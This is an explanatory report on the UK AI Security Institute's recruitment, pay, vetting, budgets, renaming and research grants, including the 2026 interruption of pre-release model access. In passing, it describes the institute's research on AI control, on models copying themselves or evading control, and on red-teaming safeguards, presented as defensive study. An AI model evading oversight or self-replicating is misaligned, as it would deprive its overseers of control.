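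Owen defended exceptions by saying that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in some fields, and gave AI as an example. People appointed this way must still follow the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality. She denied that the Commission had lowered its standards for the institute. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, goes further in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He thinks that standard methods, such as hiding candidates' names and using the same panel assessment for everyone, can make unusual technical talent harder to recognise.

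On merit, this defence is fairly convincing. A competition that takes months can only choose from the people still available at the end, who in this market may not include the best applicants. The defence is weaker on openness, because a job can be advertised in a week or two. In its review, the Commission told departments to make the search for candidates as open as possible even when they use an exception, and to fill the post by full competition as soon as they can. In its annual report for 2022–23, it had also urged departments to rely less on short-term appointments, only a year or two before it began raising DSIT's allowance.

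### Vetting, nationality and residence

A class approval does not speed up security vetting, the background checks that decide who may see secret material. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the requirements vary by role and that some roles need no vetting. The two lower levels of vetting, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten.

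The institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for its other roles must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having the right to live in the UK permanently. The exceptions among technical roles are in the most sensitive work. For example, the institute's *Research Scientist* advert for a post on chemical and biological risks limited which nationalities could apply and made continued employment conditional on Developed Vetting.

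These rules fit badly with temporary appointments. Suppose a researcher moves from San Francisco to London on a 24-month contract. The institute can employ her and get her a visa, but she will usually have to live in the UK for two years before she qualifies for Security Clearance, and by then her contract will be ending. She cannot get Developed Vetting in that time. She can still do plenty of useful research, but not the classified work that was one of the government's main reasons for wanting researchers of its own. Wallich similarly complains that experts without a long history of UK residence cannot share what they know in classified settings.

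### When the 24 months end

An exception covers only one appointment. According to the explanatory notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, someone hired by exception must normally win any further civil service post through open competition. The Commission lets departments make some temporary staff permanent without a competition, but only in the most junior grades, far below those of the institute's researchers.

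The alternative is an extension, which the Commission usually approves. In the year to March 2025, it considered 49 requests to extend appointments at or above Pay Band 2, approving 41 in full and six in part. Most of these requests concerned secondments, so they are only a rough guide to how it would treat the institute's. For less senior staff, it considered 233 requests to extend appointments beyond two years or beyond a term it had already approved, and refused four. It can also agree to a number of extensions in advance through a class approval.

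The two-year limit is therefore less strict than it looks, although a researcher with another offer can hardly count on an extension that DSIT has not yet requested. The five junior technical staff hired in the summer of 2024 would have reached the limit in the summer of 2026 if they had received the full term. DSIT withheld their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether they stayed. The 24 months end in about spring 2027 for the first of the 15 people on the 2025 list.

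## Pay, and what is offered in place of higher pay

The exceptions let the institute hire researchers faster, but it still had to persuade them to take a government salary. For most technical staff, that salary is between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

### The technical pay scale

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers to attack the safeguards on AI models, gives the full pay scale and has a deadline of 30 September 2026. Each salary consists of a civil service base salary and a technical allowance for specialists. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into the employee's pension, and the last column of the table gives the resulting sum.

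| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

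For the employee, the technical talent allowance is ordinary pay. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, explains that "base salary" and "technical talent allowance" are civil service terms and that staff can spend the allowance as they like. The institute keeps these posts outside the civil service's existing pay framework for digital and data specialists because the posts require deep expertise in frontier AI.

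Because pay is split between a base salary and an allowance, a rise in the base salary can increase pension contributions without increasing total pay. In an advert from April 2026, the AI Security Institute gave the base salary for Level 4 as £42,495. By September the base salary was £4,860 higher, but the total was still £85,000 to £95,000 because the institute had cut the allowance by the same amount. A recruit hired at the bottom of Level 4 in September would therefore get the same pay as one hired in April, but about £1,400 more in pension contributions.

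In April 2024 the institute advertised a post at Levels 5 and 6 with total pay of £105,000 to £135,000. Those levels had the same minimum and maximum in September 2026, although inflation had reduced what the money would buy. In September 2025 the institute said it would consider paying a research director more than the usual maximum of £145,000.

### One package worked out

A researcher at Level 7 gets a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The adverts give a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, but this applies only to the base, so it comes to £21,613, or 14.9 per cent of the total salary. This brings the whole package to £166,613. If the contribution applied to the allowance as well, it would be £42,007, about £20,400 more.

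The civil service pension is a defined benefit scheme, which promises an income in retirement rather than a pot of money. The employer pays contributions that the employee cannot take as cash. A career official may value the pension highly, but a 28-year-old from California on a two-year contract will probably care much less about a small British pension that starts in about 40 years.

### Officials, leaders and the Prime Minister

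The institute's policy and operations staff are on ordinary civil service pay. In March 2026 its job advert *Strategy Lead* offered £54,415 to £64,995, with newcomers expected to start at the minimum. The advert asked for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" who could advise ministers directly. At the minimum, the strategy lead would earn £10,585 less than the most junior researcher on the technical scale. The gap shrinks to about £6,400 when pension contributions are included, because the strategy lead's whole salary counts towards the pension.

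In July the AI Security Institute advertised the post of *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* at a salary of £44,620. The job covers pay and retention, including the technical allowances. The allowance alone for one Level 7 researcher is more than one and a half times the Lead's salary.

In June 2026 the institute advertised for two leaders, offering £100,000 to £162,500 for a director (*Director AISI*) and £230,000 to £240,000 for a chief research officer (*Chief Research Officer*). The people appointed may have negotiated different salaries. The institute described the two as equal co-leaders of about 200 staff, yet on the advertised ranges the research chief would earn at least £67,500 more. The likely reason is competition from AI companies. The research chief needed a significant body of original work on frontier AI, and people with that can work for those companies instead. The civil service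 already has plenty of people with the skills the director needed, which were running a complex organisation and advising ministers.

The chief research officer's whole salary counts towards the pension, unlike that of a researcher on the technical scale. On a salary of £230,000, the employer contributes £66,631, slightly more than a Level 3 researcher's starting salary.

The Prime Minister's pay, a common yardstick for public salaries, is roughly £170,000 to £180,000 including the salary of an MP. The chief research officer would earn at least £50,000 more than that, while everybody on the technical scale earns less than the Prime Minister. The comparison matters mainly politically, because a minister has to defend such a salary in public. It has little bearing on whether a researcher will accept the job.

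### How far the pay falls short

Many of the institute's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The Star. The newspaper converted the £145,000 maximum to about $195,000. A $2 million package would be roughly ten times that, which is the gap Hogarth described to the Lords in 2023.

The usual gap is probably less than tenfold. People tend to talk about the largest offers, and company packages often include shares that employees receive over several years, so the headline figure may cover more than one year's pay. Some of the offers were probably for jobs in San Francisco, where salaries are higher than in London. For a good but not famous safety researcher in London, the gap may be much smaller.

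The AI Security Institute's pay can look generous compared with pay at charities and universities. The Alan Turing Institute, a London charity that researches data science and AI, is a useful comparison because it also works with the government on security, although most of its research is not on AI safety. In 2026 it offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post leading a team on AI-enabled hacking techniques. Level 4 researchers at the AI Security Institute earn at least £85,000. In August the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised a research engineer's job in defence and national security at £45,505 to £51,241. The top of that range is £13,759 below the lowest salary on the government's technical scale.

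Whether joining the institute means a pay cut depends on where someone worked before. Leung took a large cut to leave OpenAI, but a postdoctoral researcher moving from a university would probably get a substantial rise.

### Unreleased models and computing power

The institute promises technical staff "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute". Compute means the computing power needed to run and train AI systems.

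Access to several companies' unreleased models is hard to get outside the institute. An academic usually has to wait until a model is released. A researcher inside a company can see its unreleased models, but seldom a competitor's. At the institute, one person can try the same attack on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and report the weaknesses while the companies can still fix them. In adverts from May 2026, the institute also described a team that works with the companies to find failures in their control measures.

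A researcher who wants to know why training made a model deceptive may well be better off at a company, because the institute lacks information about how the companies train their models. That lack matters little to a researcher who wants to break a safeguard.

The adverts describe the institute's computing power only as "ample", and whether that is accurate depends on the research. Most testing involves running a finished model many times, which takes far less computing power than training a new one, and the institute can probably supply enough for that. It is much less likely to have enough to try a new training method on a model as large as the companies' best. Irving's old belief that researchers need a company's scale still seems right for that kind of work.

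### Colleagues

The institute tells applicants that they will work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also offers a mix of disciplines that would be unusual in a university computer science department. The chemical and biological team, for example, includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists as well as machine-learning researchers.

Colleagues are a less dependable attraction than they look, because they can leave. In November 2026 the careers page still carried endorsements from Irving and from Gal, the Oxford academic who had joined in 2023, but the captions described them as "Former Chief Scientist" and "Former Research Director".

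### Freedom to publish, and its limits

The institute offers "opportunities to publish" and freedom to do research without pressure to develop a product. Its staff do publish; the misuse red team, for example, lists papers on automated attacks, corrupting a model's training data, and how to argue that a set of safeguards is adequate.

But the institute does not guarantee that researchers can publish, and it has good reasons to keep much of its research private. Publishing a detailed method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot would help people who want to misuse it, and companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if they expected the institute to publish every fault it found.

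Secrecy still hurts a researcher's career prospects, because publications help people in this field get their next job. The institute itself looked for "a demonstrated track record of peer-reviewed publications" in its advert for the red team. A researcher who spends two years on tests that nobody outside the institute can read about will have fewer publications to show the next employer. This probably most affects people who work on chemical, biological and cyber risks, because their results are the most sensitive.

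### Influence on government

The institute promises recruits that they will have "direct influence" on how governments and companies handle frontier AI and will work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In May 2026 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI, which gave the institute more direct access to a head of government than most research organisations have.

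Most researchers' influence is less direct than this suggests. A junior engineer's results may eventually reach the Prime Minister, but somebody else will usually have chosen and explained them. In March 2026 the institute had a strategy team of nine, whose job included turning technical findings into advice for ministers. The team also dealt with laws that got in the way of research, and had recently worked on reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking.

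The institute can show its effect on companies more easily, since its staff can see whether a company fixes the weaknesses they report. Company safety teams also report weaknesses and see whether they are fixed, but an institute researcher has the advantage of doing so for several companies without being paid by any of them.

The institute also offers ordinary benefits, including at least 25 days of annual leave, five days a year for learning, and occasional remote work abroad. These are unlikely to persuade someone to join if they have an offer of several times the salary.

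### The interruption of autumn 2026

Access to unreleased models is the attraction the institute controls least, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. The first sign of trouble with Washington came in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively barring foreign users. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

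On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and did not give it to the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations got access.

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (2026) reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in Parliament. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, just the previous week, before its public release. The problem then seemed confined to one company.

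On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

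Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. The White House's stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. A senior American official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with such a policy, unless American agencies had finished with the model first.

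Once a model is on general sale, the institute can use it like any other customer, but by then it is too late to find faults before the public does. Customers also normally get the model with its safeguards on, which makes it harder to measure what the model could do without them. The institute did not have even this option with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a set of American organisations.

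On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. The institute had resumed testing by the following day.

The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks. Counting from that model's launch, the institute waited about 40 days for clear permission to receive Anthropic's newest models. The gap was shorter for OpenAI's models, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra around the beginning of September.

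Neither company was under a legal order, as far as the published accounts show. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request from the White House. Hogarth and his successors had spent three years building relationships with the companies, but these could not protect the institute's access once the companies' own government objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

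### What the interruption did to recruitment

The institute kept recruiting throughout. The red team's advert, which promised access to pre-release models, was open until 30 September, so some people must have applied while newspapers were reporting that the promise had failed. On 12 October the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight adverts, including one for possible research directors. In November the careers page still promised early access. It listed no open technical roles, but it had listed none in March either, so this is not a sign that the institute had stopped hiring.

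There seem to be no public figures for how many people applied, refused offers or resigned during those 17 days, so any effect on recruitment has to be inferred. The immediate effect was probably small, because the institute's selection process can involve six stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with its leaders, and few candidates would have had to make their decision in that time.

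The longer-term effect could be larger. A careful candidate now has to consider that Washington could cut off access again, perhaps for months, during a contract that may last only two years. That risk matters most to people who would test new models before release. Losing access would hardly affect someone studying alignment on models that anyone can download. If the interruption did make recruitment harder, the institute should see this first on its testing teams, which do its best-known work.

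### Whether low pay selects for commitment

Paying less than the companies do is arguably useful. The institute needs people who care about the public interest, and it cannot easily test for this in an interview, where every candidate will claim to care. Turning down a much larger salary is better evidence than any interview answer. A researcher who has done so may also be harder for a company to win over, which matters when the job is to judge that company's products.

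Accepting low pay shows commitment only in people who had a better offer, and almost all of them are senior recruits from industry. Leung clearly showed it, as did the staff who refused multimillion-dollar packages. But £65,000 is a very good salary for a recent graduate without an offer from a company, so accepting it is not evidence of commitment. The same is true of many academics.

Even researchers who do give up higher pay to join the institute may be committed to AI safety rather than to the institute itself. The institute is one of several places where they can work on safety, and many would have reason to leave if they came to believe that they would be more useful on a company's safety team.

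### Whether it selects for youth and short stays

The opposing argument starts with the financial sacrifice, which grows with experience. The technical scale stops at £145,000, while companies can keep raising their offers to the best people. A 25-year-old with no children can put off a high salary for two years without much difficulty, but a 40-year-old with a family and a London mortgage gives up more and may need the money sooner.

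Some evidence supports this. Xander Davies, who helps to lead the misuse red team, was 25 in May 2026 and had joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. That month the institute advertised a six-month post on its human influence team as suitable for recent master's graduates and early-stage doctoral students. In 2025 it asked candidates for research director to join for at least 12 months, a short time for someone running a research programme. When it advertised leadership posts in June 2026, it expected the director to stay for three years but the chief research officer for only one.

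Pay is not the only possible cause of short stays and a young staff. Many technical staff are on fixed-term contracts and would stay only briefly at any salary. Young people are common in AI research generally, and Davies could be leading a team at 25 because he is very good at it. Without data on staff ages and lengths of stay, outsiders cannot separate the effect of pay from that of the contracts.

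AI changes so quickly that a steady supply of people who have recently worked at AI companies may be worth more to the institute than long service. But short stays also mean that the institute keeps having to replace its most experienced people, and new recruits take time to learn how to work in government.

The second argument seems stronger for senior posts, and the institute's leaders appear to agree. In July 2026 they described pay and retention as top priorities, which they would probably not have done if low pay reliably brought in people who wanted to stay. They also offered at least £85,000 more than the top of the technical scale when they needed a chief research officer.

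## Growth in staff and money, and the change of name in 2025

When the institute advertised for two leaders in June 2026, it told candidates that they would run an organisation of about 200 staff. That is probably the best public figure for its size, though other published figures differ. The Star gave "roughly 100 employees" in May, and press reports in April put the total at about 250.

### How many people work there

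The lowest figure is almost certainly a count of technical staff only. On its website, the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, wrote of "over a 100 technical staff" when DSIT (2026) published its annual report for the year to March 2026. A reporter who heard that number could easily have mistaken it for the total headcount.

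The figure of 250 is harder to explain. It may include contractors and people on loan from other employers, or officials who work on AI elsewhere in government. Two years earlier, a DSIT minister answered a question in Parliament about staff working on AI risks by saying that the AI Policy Directorate and the institute had roughly 200 officials between them (Bhatti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute had about 23 technical researchers at the time, so anybody who took the 200 for its own staff would have greatly overstated its size. It is unclear whether the press made a similar mistake in 2026.

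The institute most likely had about 200 staff in mid-2026. It gave that number to people applying to manage those staff, who would soon have discovered a serious error. The number also fits the other official figure, since it allows for just over 100 technical staff and somewhat fewer than 100 others. But it is a round number, and the true figure could easily have been 180 or 220.

The technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024. If it passed 100 around March 2026, it grew by about three people a month, compared with two a month in early 2024. At a steady pace it would have had about 52 people by the end of 2024, just inside Hogarth's target of 50 to 60. The institute must have recruited people faster than the team grew, because it also had to replace those who left.

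In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still claimed over 100 technical staff on its home page, and added that it was "scaling quickly". "Over 100" is a minimum, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team had 105 people by then or 150.

### Whether it is one of the largest safety employers

In December 2025 a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. That is probably true. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, but the obvious rival is the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has far less money.

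The Star compared the £360 million of government money behind the British institute with the $10 million that its American counterpart would receive in 2026. This exaggerates the difference, because the British figure covers several years. The British institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, which is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, or nearly nine times the American budget. With 200 staff, it spends about £330,000 per person, including salaries and computing. At the same rate, the American centre could support about 23 people. This estimate is rough because American salaries are higher and the centre may borrow staff from other agencies.

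It is much less certain that the institute is one of the largest employers of safety researchers overall, including companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have teams working on safety, and a fair ranking would have to count those teams in the same way as the institute's. The institute's technical staff include software engineers who maintain testing tools and specialists such as virologists. A count of a company's alignment researchers would leave out people in such roles, as well as engineers who build safeguards as part of a product team.

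With more than 100 technical staff, the institute is probably among the larger employers in AI safety, broadly defined, a field that was very small in 2023. It would rank lower if the definition covered only alignment and control, because much of its work is on testing and misuse. Outsiders cannot tell how much lower without team-by-team figures from the institute and the companies.

### How much money the institute has

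The published budgets are as hard to compare as the headcounts, because some cover one year, some cover several, and some have no stated period.

DSIT (2026) gave the annual research budgets in a memorandum explaining its spending plans to Parliament. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, reported the latest addition in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October.

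| Amount | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | From April 2023, no end date given | Start-up funding for the Taskforce |
| £69 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | Research and development budget |
| £60 million | April 2026 to March 2027 | Research and development budget |
| £66 million | Each financial year | The institute's description of its funding |
| £360 million | None given | Total government backing reported in May 2026 |
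| £120 million | None given | Additional investment announced in October 2026 |

The three annual figures are close, so they probably refer to much the same money. The £69 million is calculated from DSIT's statement that the 2026–27 budget was £9 million lower than the previous year's. DSIT's figures cover only research and development and may leave out some of the institute's running costs. They are also planned amounts, and DSIT told Parliament that they were not a firm spending commitment.

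The institute's research budget was due to fall by 13 per cent in 2026–27. DSIT explained only that this was in line with the Spending Review, the multi-year settlement that the Treasury had published in June 2025. DSIT's total research budget was rising by 3.5 per cent, and that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects, by almost 20 per cent. The institute's £60 million was about 0.4 per cent of the department's £14 billion for research. Although ministers often praised the institute, by these figures it was not one of DSIT's spending priorities in early 2026.

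The newspaper's £360 million is more than the institute could have spent by May 2026, so it must include money promised for later years. The original £100 million and the two annual research budgets add up to £229 million, including spending up to March 2027. Even if the £100 million had run out after one year and the institute had received another £66 million for 2024–25, the total would be only £295 million. The initial £100 million plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million, which is close to the newspaper's figure, although the government may have reached its total in some other way.

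Some of the first £100 million may not have gone to safety research, because the Taskforce originally had wider duties, which stayed in DSIT when the institute began.

The Treasury's extra £120 million more than reverses the cut, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money covers. In the same announcement, the Treasury promised £10 million "per year" for studying AI's effects on jobs. It did not say "per year" about the institute's money, so the £120 million is probably a total for several years. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and raise a £60 million budget by two-thirds, while over four years the increase would be half. The Treasury wants the institute to spend the money on testing, research and technical standards.

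The Budget also created a possible competitor for staff. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the government would spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The institute already studies how models might escape control, so the new unit will probably try to hire some of the same people.

### What the money buys

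Salaries seem to take up less than half of the institute's budget. With pension contributions, 100 technical staff earning £110,000 each, the middle of Level 5 on the technical scale, would cost about £12.8 million a year. Another 100 staff earning £54,415 each, the starting salary for the strategy lead, would cost about £7 million with pension contributions. The total of just under £20 million is 30 per cent of £66 million. Employers' national insurance and higher salaries for senior staff would raise the share, but probably not to half.

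The rest has to pay for computing, contractors, grants to outside researchers and other expenses. If this estimate is roughly right, total funding probably did not limit the institute to about 100 researchers. The institute could have moved a few million pounds from other spending and hired dozens more if it had found suitable people at the salaries it was allowed to pay. Its leaders may instead have thought computing and outside research were better uses of the money.

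The institute says it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, which its own budget may not include. This access comes through the AI Research Resource and the programme to build an exascale supercomputer, a machine capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second. The £1.5 billion covers machines that the institute can ask to use but shares with other researchers.

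### The research teams

The institute lists seven examples of its research areas on its website. The table adds the chemical and biological team and the criminal misuse team, which have their own staff and vacancies.

| Area | What the staff study |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much AI systems can help with cyberattacks |
| Chemical and biological risks | How much they can help somebody to make a weapon |
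| Criminal misuse | How criminals use AI, and how to reduce the harm |
| Safeguards | Whether protections against misuse work |
| Alignment | Whether AI systems behave as intended, and how to improve this |
| Control | How to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned |
| Autonomy | Whether systems can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control |
| Human influence | How AI could change people's views or reduce their independence |
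| Societal resilience | How society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI |

The skills the institute looks for have shifted towards engineering. In 2023 the Taskforce wanted experience of frontier AI above all. In 2025, seven of the 15 appointments on the Civil Service Commission's list were of software or research engineers, and three were in research and data science. The vacancies in October 2026 included an engineering post even in human influence, which might once have seemed to need mainly psychologists.

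These lists and adverts cover only some of the hiring, but the shift makes sense. A few experts can prepare a summit demonstration with improvised software. By July 2026, however, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. Its staff need to run the same tests quickly on each new model and compare the findings with earlier results, which requires reliable software and people to maintain it.

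The institute also gives away some of this software, including Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models that Mian called an international reference point. In June 2026 it released more of the software behind its tests, along with an "Engineering Playbook". These releases may help recruitment by giving engineers public work to show a future employer.

The institute still needs researchers and has also hired for subjects that were not prominent in 2023. The clearest example is crime, which ministers added to its work when they changed its name.

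### What ministers said about the new name

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities on which the staff had "always focussed". These were serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

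On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said other parts of DSIT would deal with those subjects, and gave as examples the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination in AI systems, and the department's work on checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

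Kyle also launched a criminal misuse team to do joint research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and crime. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether anyone can download them ("open") or not ("closed"). He promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of the national security community.

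Kyle's remit for the institute extended beyond misuse by people. Citing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, he said that the government also had to consider risks "from the models themselves". Researchers call this concern loss of control, and alignment research is largely an attempt to prevent it. But Kyle did not use the terms "loss of control" or "alignment", and he mentioned the concern near the end of both documents, after the weapons, hackers and criminals.

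### How far the remit had really changed

Kyle was partly right that the new name described what the staff already did. Hogarth had told the Lords in September 2023 that he was putting national security risks first, and from early on the institute had tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking.

But the original remit was broader than Kyle implied. Harm to society was one of the four subjects the Taskforce chose for its demonstrations at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, though she soon left. It is unclear how much research on bias the institute ever did, so the renaming may have ended little existing work while making much future work unlikely.

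Moving the subject to other parts of DSIT was an imperfect substitute. The institute received unreleased models from the companies, and Kyle did not suggest that the Fairness Innovation Challenge would too.

### What critics objected to

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Its concern is understandable, because bias and misinformation affect many people now, whereas an AI-assisted biological attack may never occur. A government body with rare expertise and access could do useful work on either problem.

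The best reply is that the institute has few researchers and that other people can study bias more easily than weapons. Academics can test a public chatbot for discrimination without the secret knowledge that some weapons tests require. This is a good reason to put security first, though it doesn't show that the institute had to exclude bias altogether.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had a different objection. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The statement argued that such use was itself dangerous, partly because frontier models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit.

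There is little public evidence that the institute became a supplier of military AI. Kyle told Onwurah that its staff worked with the defence laboratory to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Assessing whether a model could help to make a weapon is quite different from building the model into a weapon. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot rule out work of the kind AI Now feared. Even if the institute did no such work, AI Now could still have been right about the rest of the government.

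Adam Beaumont, who became interim director later in 2025, took a more favourable view of the year. In *Our 2025 year in review*, he wrote that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" (Beaumont, 2025). He had joined only a few months earlier, though, so he had no inside experience of the institute under its old name.

### What it did afterwards

In July 2025, five months after Kyle announced the criminal misuse team, the institute was advertising for someone to lead its work and for a research engineer to test how AI agents could help criminals. UKTN reported that the work would cover modelling the risks, technical research and "interventions", but that the institute had not yet decided what the interventions would be.

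It also followed Kyle's instruction to test models wherever they came from. In autumn 2026 its staff compared two open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. The institute can download such models without asking their developers or the White House, so this part of its testing could continue when the American companies withheld their new models.

The institute continued to work on loss of control. In October 2025, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd of Effra, 2025), a government answer in the House of Lords, listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber, chemical-biological and criminal risks. By then the institute had hired a head of alignment, at a salary or grade high enough to appear on the Commission's list. It is unlikely to have used one of its special appointments for this role if it meant to drop the subject.

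The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its main publication of 2025, also covered how well models could work without human help. The report, published in December, found that models succeeded at more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. Staff also tested skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power or passing identity checks. Success on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The institute still thought it unlikely that a model could copy itself in the real world at that time.

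The institute also continued its research on society, except for work on bias. The Trends Report covered people's use of AI for emotional support and for researching political questions. The human influence team published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 the team released RealityTest, which tests whether an AI system identifies itself as AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech.

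Some of this is close to the subjects Kyle had excluded. A study of whether chatbots change political opinions is relevant to debates about free speech, even though the researchers do not decide what anyone may say. The institute seems to distinguish between measuring how AI affects people, which it still does, and judging whether a system is fair, which it leaves to others.

Research on the models themselves has, if anything, become more prominent since the change of name, so the fear that "security" would push it out has turned out to be mostly wrong. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote a public letter to Burnham about loss of human control.

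The institute's technical team kept growing after February 2025, so the new name did not stop recruitment. The change may still have put off some applicants. Researchers mainly interested in discrimination had little reason to apply after Kyle's statement, but neither the institute nor DSIT appears to have published figures showing how many of them had applied before.

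## Research grants to people outside the institute

Since October 2024 the institute has also funded safety research by people it doesn't employ, through three grant schemes. The Alignment Project, by far the largest, has awarded over £27 million, some of it from AI companies, charities and other governments.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
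| Total | About £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | £15 million at launch, later over £27 million |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | Usually £50,000–£1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No figure | 60 |

The institute has also paid for smaller pieces of outside work. Its *Blog* lists a bounty, launched in November 2024, for new tests of dangerous capabilities, and a study that the institute paid the research group Epoch AI to do on how far AI might automate AI research.

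### Systemic AI Safety Grants

The government announced a scheme to fund research on systemic safety at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The institute opened it that October, offering seed grants for a year's work. Systemic safety means protecting the systems society relies on, such as hospitals, banks and transport, as organisations build AI into them.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment of applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel under Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, then assessed the 82, and in April 2025 the institute chose 20, about one in 15 of the original applications.

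Many winners would have been unlikely candidates for a job at the institute. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studies AI risks in the workplace, and the science centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator won a grant for work on AI in hazardous industries. Other projects were closer to the institute's own research. Adel Bibi and colleagues at Oxford, for example, are studying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer.

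Twenty grants of the maximum size would cost £4 million, the same as the first-phase figure on Granted AI, a funding listings site. The site lists the whole scheme as worth £8.5 million and open only to researchers based in the UK. In its call for applications, the institute promised larger awards in later rounds, but it does not appear to have held those rounds.

### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened the Challenge Fund less than three weeks after ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The fund's subjects fitted the new name and included cyberattacks, misuse, and ways of protecting a model's safeguards from people trying to get round them. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply.

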